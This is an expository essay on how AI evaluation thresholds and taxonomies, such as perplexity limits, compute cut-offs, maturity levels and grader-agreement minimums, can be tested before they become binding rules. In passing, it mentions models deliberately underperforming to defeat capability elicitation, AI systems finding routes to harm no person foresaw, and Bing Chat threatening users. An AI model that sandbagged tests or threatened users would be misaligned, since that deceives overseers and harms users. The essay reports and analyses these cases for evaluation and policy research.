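# Testing AI evaluation thresholds and taxonomies before making them requirements

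## What thresholds and taxonomies do in AI evaluation, and how one can be tested

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. It usually yields a score or a written judgement. Thresholds and taxonomies help developers, customers and regulators decide what to do next, which the result alone does not determine. A threshold is a value on some measure at which a judgement or an obligation changes. A taxonomy is a set of classes, such as levels of autonomy or types of hazard, with rules for assigning cases to them. Either can be published as provisional guidance, which is not binding and which its authors expect to revise, or become a requirement, a rule whose breach has consequences under a law, a contract, a standard or a company's own policy.

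One threshold still at the guidance stage comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In the central passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, and he leaves the value of the first limit to an industry standard. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step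 up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

*AgentStripes* (2026) is a taxonomy that sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) into levels of maturity. Raters use a file of evidence about an agent's code repository to rate it on a list of capabilities. The ratings combine into a level, and "gates" keep an agent at a lower level if it falls short on certain basic or safety capabilities. When the evidence file changed, the individual ratings still agreed well, but the levels matched for only 11 of 22 repositories, no better than chance.

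Both schemes can be fairly imprecise and still work as advice. A developer whose model scores 0.71 can consider the score alongside other evidence and ignore the second decimal place. But if a rule sets 0.70 as the minimum score for continuing training, a model at 0.71 can continue and one at 0.69 can't, so every company has a reason to care exactly how the score is produced. A buyer can use a maturity level as a starting point for questions, but if a contract requires a certain level, a supplier could lose the business because of which documents the rater happened to have.

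### Floors, cut-offs and proxies

Some thresholds set a minimum quality for the measurement itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes an agreement of at least 0.80 between graders when their scores decide deployment or compliance. If an evaluation falls below that minimum, its results are not evidence for or against the AI model, and the evaluators have to fix the grading first.

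A cut-off on a score, by contrast, sorts models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes company safety frameworks that name capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can test for the biological case by having novices work through a simulation of the core steps, with and without the model, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. This increase is called uplift, and the cut-off is the amount of uplift at which the developer starts treating the model as dangerous.

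A proxy threshold is set on an easily measured quantity that stands in for what matters, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or, more recently, perplexity. Developers can measure either without testing for dangerous capabilities, which is most of the appeal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a direct test, a proxy also needs evidence that it continues to track what it stands in for.

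### The vocabulary of measurement

A driving test illustrates most of the terms. The *construct* is the property the test is meant to measure, here the ability to drive safely. The examiner can't see that ability directly and has to infer it from forty minutes of driving. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about AI: each benchmark score is an inference that presupposes some theory of what being capable means, though people present scores as direct measurements of capability.

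*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. A multiple-choice test on road signs is decent evidence that a candidate knows the signs but poor evidence that the candidate can steer. The same test can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives policymakers three questions to ask: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning.

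A test can also leave out part of what it is meant to measure. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods fluently) accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for 31.2%. The analysis found no coverage of evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

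*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is across graders, runs or items. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable but wrong. Caban gives a similar example from AI, an automatic grader that marks an answer correct if it contains the word "Paris". If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is", the grader gives it full marks every time, so no measure of consistency would expose the fault.

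*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports the reverse failure. Three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health and agreed poorly on every factor. Agreement was worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was −0.203. Their disagreements followed differences in clinical framework, so a larger panel probably would not have resolved them.

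Raw agreement should be corrected for chance because it can make raters look more consistent than they are. If two restaurant inspectors each pass 90% of restaurants at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, another common coefficient, corrects for this. It is calculated as (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed share of agreement and *e* is the share expected by chance. The two inspectors would have a kappa of about zero.

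Repeating a test is the usual remedy for unreliability, and it works better for people than for AI models. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, writes an observed score as a true score plus a random error: φ = θ + ε. The errors average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models break this assumption, since their performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. They add a term for each:

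φ = θ + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + ε

Running the same test a thousand times with the same phrasing shrinks ε and leaves s where it was.

A *criterion* is an outcome outside the test that its scores can be checked against. For the driving test, it might be a driver's record of collisions over the following two years. (Stanford HAI uses the word differently, for anything directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic.) Criteria are scarce for the most serious AI risks. Checking whether a test of weapons assistance predicts real attacks would require data from real attacks. Simulated tasks with novices are a partial substitute.

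A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A *false positive* flags a case that should not be flagged, as when a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. A *false negative* misses a case that should be flagged, as when the alarm stays silent during a fire. Jo and Wilson use the detection of a rare disease to show why accuracy alone misleads. As an invented example, suppose 10 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, or about 500. Declaring everyone healthy would be more accurate, at 99.9%, but would find none of the sick people. Error rates therefore mean little unless we know which population the test will be used on and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

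### A threshold written as a hypothesis

With these terms a threshold can take a form that evidence could refute:

> For models in population M and use U, a score of at least *t* on test T identifies property P, with a false-positive rate of at most *a* and a false-negative rate of at most *b*.

In symbols, Pr(score ≥ *t* | P absent) ≤ *a* and Pr(score < *t* | P present) ≤ *b*. For perplexity, the comparisons with *t* reverse because lower scores indicate stronger models. For a minimum level of agreement, M is a population of evaluations and P is grading good enough to base the decision on. Leaving out any of the letters makes the statement harder to refute. Without *a* and *b*, for example, a defender can dismiss any number of missed cases as exceptions.

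The hypothesis covers the measurement. A decision to impose the threshold adds a claim about consequences, which gives four claims in all:

1. The score tracks P.
2. The value *t* is well placed.
3. Both of these hold for new models and tasks.
4. Making the threshold binding does more good than leaving it advisory.

The split is a way to sort evidence, not an established scheme from psychometrics (the science of mental measurement). It is useful because each claim can fail while the others hold, and each failure needs a different fix. The perplexity proposal already has some evidence or argument bearing on all four claims.

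Two models with the same score and clearly different amounts of P would count against the first claim. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives such a pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz also reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models with similar loss can differ in capability because loss describes a model after its first stage of training and does not depend on the second, reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

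The size of the failure is harder to judge. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that a rise of one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, whereas no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a 22-point gap doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in capability. Pachocki also proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The evidence counts against using perplexity alone, but much less against using it as one input among several.

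A direct test of the same claim can fail by rewarding the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length without improving human skill. A novice trial would provide evidence of this if graders preferred the longer laboratory plans but participants with the model could do no more at the bench than participants without it.

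A score can rank every model correctly even if the threshold is in the wrong place. Evidence against the second claim would be a run of models that show the dangerous property on the permitted side, or of harmless models on the forbidden side. There is little to check so far for perplexity. Pachocki reaches the 0.68 to 0.7 window by extrapolating from recent progress and admits to not knowing what the new capabilities will be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted where on the axis each capability would fall. The window may be a sensible guess, but it comes with no error rates.

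Testing the third claim requires a held-out test, which checks the threshold on models or tasks that weren't used to set it. If the threshold works for one company's models but not for another's, that is evidence against the claim. Davidmanheim raises this objection to any naive comparison of perplexity between OpenAI and Anthropic. Perplexity is calculated from per-token loss, which is the total loss on a passage divided by the number of tokens, the chunks of text that models read. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the second splits it into 175, its loss is 0.52 per token, and it appears to have gone far past a limit that the first has only just reached. This defect looks fixable, for instance by dividing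 by characters instead of tokens, though Mowshowitz notes that training methods and data sets also affect the score.

It would count against the fourth claim if companies met the threshold but the danger moved elsewhere, or if they acted just as carefully when the threshold was only advisory. Lorica reports two worries of the first kind from Anthropic about a limit on pretraining. Labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Nobody has observed either effect, because no such limit is in force. On the other hand, a rough threshold that every competitor respects might do more good than a precise one that each is free to ignore, so the fourth claim could hold even if the first three are weak.

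### A taxonomy written as a hypothesis

Unlike a threshold, a taxonomy involves no prediction about a single cut point. The hypothesis to test is that users given the same cases assign them to the same classes, that the classes cover the cases that arise, and that the classes differ in something that matters for the decision.

Disagreement between independent users is evidence against the first part, and *AgentStripes* shows that it has to be measured on the final levels, which a contract would cite, as well as on the individual ratings. Across different evidence files, alpha for the individual ratings was 0.812, but kappa for the final levels was 0.09, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.42. Anyone who checked only the ratings would have passed the scheme. The gates probably explain some of the gap, since a single rating there can hold back a whole agent, and agreement on whether the evidence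 allowed those capabilities to be rated at all fell from 0.81 with the same file to 0.29 with different ones.

The choice of coefficient can matter as much. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven governance mechanisms on an ordered four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on two. Kappa is 0.74 if large disagreements count much more heavily than small ones, and 0.53 if all disagreements count alike. If the required minimum were 0.60, the first figure would pass and the second would fail. The raters' instructions fixed the weighting before anyone compared ratings, so nobody could choose the higher figure afterwards, but seven cases are too few to support strong conclusions.

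A taxonomy's coverage is weaker when cases fit none of its classes or have to be forced into one. Caban's own survey, for example, sorts 55 papers on AI evaluation by whether they properly report agreement between graders, and places 44 of them (80%) in one of four classes of failure. Five of those 44 conducted no grading study, so they had no agreement to report. Caban discloses this, and excluding the five barely changes the rate, to 39 of 50 (78%). But a rule that penalized papers in the failure classes would treat those five unfairly.

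The last part is the easiest to take for granted. People may agree perfectly on which agents belong at which level, and the levels may cover every agent on the market, yet agents at the top may cause as many incidents per task as agents at the bottom. If the levels are meant for deciding how much human supervision an agent needs, that finding would show that the taxonomy doesn't work for that purpose.

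## Three views on when a threshold or taxonomy should become binding

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets some requirements with a numerical threshold and others with general wording. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), and its developer then takes on extra duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those in some medical devices, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify that level. Critics say that the training threshold is arbitrary and that the accuracy requirement is unenforceable.

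Both complaints are about how much someone must establish before a threshold or taxonomy becomes binding. Some writers would test it first. Others would set it now and correct it as evidence comes in. A third group would do without fixed numbers and have assessors judge the evidence for each use. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification.

### Test first

People feel reassured when a model passes a safety test, even if the test is unreliable. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) traces this problem to the procedure AI developers already follow. A developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs simpler stand-in tasks for each, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards. If it fails, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

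That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The list has to include every serious route to harm. The stand-in tasks have to be necessary steps, so that a model that fails them can't reach the dangerous result some other way. And the testers have to draw out everything the model can do (called elicitation), even if the model deliberately underperforms.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, because experts can work out roughly what human attackers would try. They currently see no way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might find approaches that no person would consider. Forecasts about the next model need further assumptions. For example, a company that watches for early warning signs assumes they will appear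 far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for it to stop in time. Nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap between the signs and the ability will be, or whether there will be one.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that where regulation relies on evaluations, developers should have to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one, and outside experts should review the justifications. For a novice trial of biological uplift, the developer might have to declare that the novices resemble likely attackers, that the simulation includes the hardest steps, and that the novices got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. If the developer can't support those statements, the trial is evidence only about those novices and those steps. Barnett and Thiergart would still run such tests, but they warn against the "false sense of security" that comes from using them to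 argue that a system is safe.

Outsiders couldn't carry out that review for many published evaluations, because the reports leave out necessary information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt template. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% margin in 51.9% of cases, so a model near a cut-off could pass or fail depending on who ran the test. These are public results, mostly on ordinary benchmarks. Developers may document their confidential tests of dangerous capabilities better, but a regulator would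 have to see those records to know.

An untested threshold can also do harm that nobody has weighed. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that neither the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP nor the 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order came with a reason for choosing that number over a higher or lower one. Regulators spend their time on harmless models if the threshold is too low, and it becomes "decorative" if it is too high. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that a badly placed threshold could draw safety staff away from existing risks. Cohere develops AI models, and Hooker led its research lab at the time, so both had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check whether the EU law and the executive order include reasons for their numbers.

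Hooker's other reason for testing first is that "when policy is introduced, it is often hard to change". The American figure probably shaped the European debate before anyone had defended it. Hooker therefore wants governments to invite technical reports from a range of experts before adopting a threshold, and would accept a hard threshold only if scientific consensus supported it.

The demand for evidence has support well beyond the measurement literature. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this demand and collects several examples of it. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should "meet a high evidentiary standard". The first milestone they propose is a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to "empirical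 evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing rules alone until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the computer systems people already use.

### Set lines now and correct them

While regulators wait for evidence, developers keep choosing their own limits. Casper and colleagues argue that this evidence is also skewed. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users, and Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. There is also no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed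 it.

Insisting on proof of danger before making a rule can make that proof harder to get. Lawyers advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may read the documents to a jury. Casper and colleagues conclude that companies will tend not to document dangers unless a rule requires it.

Casper and colleagues rest their case on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process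 measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

If a government requires developers to register every model above a compute threshold and sets the threshold too low, some companies will fill in forms for harmless models. Casper and colleagues call that risk "practically negligible" beside the harms that AI might do to society. The argument works well for registration. They don't claim that it carries over to a rule that stops a company from releasing a model, and it would not, because a false positive there could do a lot of harm to the company and its users.

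They also distrust some of the people who ask for more evidence. Five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had company ties that it didn't disclose, and a later disclaimer mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The parallel is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show whether the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on smoking was.

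Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for companies to excuse whatever result they get. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it has specified that level. Once the company has estimated the risk, it has strong incentives to judge that risk acceptable. Other industries set limits beforehand. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Society will find it hard to agree on such a figure for AI, and Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the discussion early.

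If each company sets its own thresholds, they may also become less strict over time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading developers' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would lead to additional harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. Because the companies often rely on private tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

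A company with a weak trigger can claim much the same commitment to safety as a company with a strict one, which puts pressure on the strict company to loosen its own. Anterola and colleagues call this "a potential race to the bottom". They propose common minimums, each with a shared way of measuring, that companies could exceed. For cyber and biological risks, they would derive the minimums from expected harm.

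A rough threshold may be good enough if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. On this argument, a compute threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, even if it doesn't measure danger, and regulators can adjust it when it no longer identifies them.

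### Avoid fixed numbers

EU product law has long left numbers out. Legislators state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards, so that the law doesn't go out of date with the technology, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* Article 15 follows this pattern. It applies to systems as different as exam software and medical scanners, and no single figure would suit them all.

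A numerical threshold would also depend on an unstated moral choice. Consider an app that checks moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If it misses a cancer, the patient may go without treatment. If it flags a harmless mole, the patient has some anxious days and an unnecessary appointment. Ordinary accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. A developer could count a missed cancer as, say, fifty times worse, but statistics can't settle how many needless appointments are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. The Act instead requires providers to list the metrics they used, justify them for the system in question, and report accuracy for the groups of people it affects. Once this obligation applies, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million.

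The Act treats general-purpose models similarly once they fall under the stricter regime. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name them. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, find that American regulators also avoid prescribing methods, and call evaluation "deliberately under-specified". They attribute this to how fast the field moves and how closely an evaluation depends on the system's design, which would make detailed rules "fragile and quickly obsolete".

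The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in more detail how an assessor might proceed without a fixed pass mark. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. One of its examples is an invented Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company running the new trial wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants, who could then go home. The FDA recommends seven steps:

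1. Define the question. Here it is which participants don't need to stay.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will count. In this case the model alone decides.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong one. Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible in this use. The plan describes the model and its training data, and the company tests the model on separate data. The riskier the use, the stricter the performance criteria.
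5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

A second example changes only the AI system's influence on the decision. A manufacturer of Drug B uses an AI camera system to check that vials contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequences are again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch by other means. The camera system therefore has less influence on the decision, which lowers the model risk to medium and lightens the manufacturer's burden of proof.

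When the evidence for a model falls short, the company can add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of that is enough, it has to revise or give up the proposed use. The FDA also expects companies to keep monitoring a model while they use it, since its performance can change when the incoming data change.

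The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft thirteen months after publication, when Davies (2026) described it in *The FDA*. The FDA did not write it for tests of whether an AI model is dangerous, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If a benchmark score alone determines whether a company may release a model, the score has high influence and needs strong evidence behind it. If a high score only prompts a longer investigation, a rougher benchmark is enough.

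Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk, such as specialised tests for biological dangers, and then examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the threshold rises as incomes do. Regulators would know roughly how many models to expect each year and could hire enough staff to examine them. The weakness is that a model's rank shows only how risky it is compared with that year's other models. If half of all new models were dangerous, most of the dangerous ones would fall outside the top 10% and go unexamined. Regulators would also still have to examine the top-ranked models in a year when none were dangerous.

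### Can anyone audit a judgement?

The usual objection to relying on judgement is that outsiders can't check it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that Article 15 will be hard to implement, assess and enforce. Most providers assess their own systems, and an outside auditor questioning a provider's choice of metric usually has less access to the system and fewer resources than the provider. The European standards now in preparation will probably set out procedures and leave the hardest choices to providers. A company could then properly document a metric that makes its system look good, and an authority would struggle to identify which rule it had broken.

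An American case shows that a threshold alone doesn't solve this problem. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the government tests the cyber capabilities of AI models against a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers, act as independent assessors and that the agencies make the final decision.

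So an audit depends on more than whether a rule contains a number. Other experts can challenge a decision if the assessor publishes the criteria, evidence and reasons for it, but not if the same assessor applies a secret number. El Filali and Bedar want organisations to keep their test suites, thresholds and grading rules on record for this purpose, since accountability is otherwise reduced to "informal judgment and retrospective justification". A published number is still easier to check, because anyone with the score can see at once which side of it a model is on, whereas checking a reasoned judgement takes expertise and time.

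### Common ground and mixed positions

The three views differ less on light requirements than on demanding ones. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, and Casper and colleagues want early action mainly on registration and disclosure, which commit governments to much less. The FDA also asks for more evidence when a model has more influence over a decision and when mistakes would be more serious.

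Writers on compute thresholds propose a similar division of roles. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as a first filter and dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for safety measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute thresholds as "one tool among many" and argues that asking whether capability thresholds are better is misguided, since the two can supplement each other. Even Hooker would allow compute as part of an index, provided regulators specified how to count it.

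There is also wide agreement that developers should document what they did and let someone else examine it. Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions, the disclosure rules Casper and colleagues propose, the technical documentation under the AI Act and the FDA's credibility report all serve this purpose. A government could require such records without first deciding where to set any threshold.

Several of these authors do not fit under a single view. Koessler and colleagues favour setting thresholds in advance, but they think risk estimates are too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the latter. Risk thresholds should "inform" what a company does, not determine it. If the estimates suggested that a capability threshold was too lax, a company might still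 keep it because it had good reason to doubt the estimates or because the capability brought large benefits. That flexibility is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it also allows some of the motivated reasoning that setting thresholds in advance was supposed to prevent.

Anterola and colleagues argue for common minimums but decline to give one for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. They calculate figures for cyberattacks, but describe the inputs as their own illustrative estimates. Their proposal for AI that automates AI research is further along, since it relies on the observed pace of progress and already covers the wording of all three companies' policies. So the most prominent recent argument for setting shared thresholds is also partly an argument for collecting more data first.

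Barnett and Thiergart are the hardest to classify because they insist on testing assumptions, much as Newsom and Casado insist on evidence, but want developers rather than government to hold back when evidence is missing. If a company can't justify the assumptions behind its safety tests, they think regulation could require it to halt development. They also accept "red lines", specific capabilities at which development must stop. People who agree that nobody has validated a threshold can therefore still disagree about whether government should wait to regulate or developers should wait to build.

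### The factual questions

Research can't settle who should bear that cost. It can settle, or at least narrow, several other disagreements:

- Where do the numbers come from? A line that someone derived from data on errors has a better claim to bind people than one borrowed from another field. Borrowing is common even in mature industries. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their risk thresholds from other industries or countries. Many ended up with the same limit for the death of an individual, one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the acceptable likelihood runs from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, a difference of a factor of 100,000.

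- Do scores transfer from one model or task to another? Common minimums require it. If scores don't transfer, as with per-token perplexity, the same minimum will be stricter for one company than for another, and case-by-case judgement looks more attractive.

- What errors does a line make, and what does each one cost? Casper and colleagues can tolerate many false positives because each costs some paperwork. Someone who wants to use the same line to block releases needs to know the error rates much more precisely.

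- Do proxies track risk? Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones, while Transformer's argument needs only the most dangerous models to be among those with the most compute. Both could be right about the models of 2024. What matters for a binding rule is whether the relationship lasts.

- Can people apply a taxonomy consistently? Doing without numbers doesn't avoid this question. The FDA leaves the rating of model risk to expert judgement, and the amount of evidence a company must produce depends on that rating. If one assessor would say medium and another high, two companies with the same model could face very different demands.

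- Can governments correct a rule once it binds? *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with the yearly increase itself growing. A line that nobody moves would therefore cover more and more models, whether or not they were dangerous. The American record so far is awkward for both sides. President Trump revoked the executive order containing the 10²⁶ threshold in January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden had signed it, so that line was not hard to remove. But it went because the government changed, and nobody had to show that the number was wrong. The same figure had by then also appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules.

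## Where proposed reliability thresholds come from

The agreement thresholds that AI evaluators cite come mostly from two older fields. One set comes from a 1977 paper that used the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis as its example, and the other from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles.

### Labels for two neurologists

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reanalysed a study in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The two neurologists put 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (43%) in the same class. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 28%, given how often each neurologist used each class. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.43 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.21. For the 69 New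 Orleans patients, it is about 0.30.

To keep their wording consistent, Landis and Koch labeled each range of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Both kappas in their example therefore count as "fair", although the two specialists disagreed about more than half of the patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. A later version by Altman, which the statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers, keeps the cut points but changes some labels, so that a kappa of 0.70 is "good" instead of "substantial".

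The bands are still in use. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) applies them to the agreement between a language model and expert reviewers of child welfare records. Caban calls it a "category error" to use them as a pass mark for AI graders, because they were meant for human raters in behavioural science. A better reason not to use them this way is that the divisions were arbitrary even for human raters, as Landis and Koch had already said.

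### Two numbers from content analysis

The values 0.67 and 0.80 come from Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar after whom Krippendorff's alpha is named. Carletta (1996) brought them to language research in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. Carletta found that researchers were reporting agreement in four incompatible ways and recommended that they use kappa instead. Carletta reported that content analysts generally regarded values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, and also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the coding is for.

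The argument for these levels was about finding associations between variables. Krippendorff claimed that researchers often can't detect an association if the coding of both variables has a reliability below 0.7. Random coding errors weaken correlations, so under the classical theory of measurement a true correlation of 0.50 shows up as 0.35 when both measures have a reliability of 0.70, and as 0.40 when both have 0.80. That matters to a researcher with a small sample, but the loss shrinks gradually as reliability rises, with no jump at 0.80. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model instead needs to know whether grading mistakes would reverse the decision.

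The numbers also became less exact as people repeated them. Carletta treated kappa and alpha as similar enough for the same guidance to cover both. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* then cited Carletta but gave the lower limit as 0.68. More importantly, alpha can count near misses as partial agreement, which basic kappa doesn't. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio think such weighted coefficients may suit many language tasks better, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

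### Caban's three tiers

Caban's tiers raise the minimum alpha with the consequences of a wrong score:

| Use of the scores | Minimum alpha | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what a model can do | 0.67 | Krippendorff's minimum |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 | Caban's proposal |
| Deciding deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting | 0.80 | Caban's proposal, equal to Krippendorff's level for reliable conclusions |

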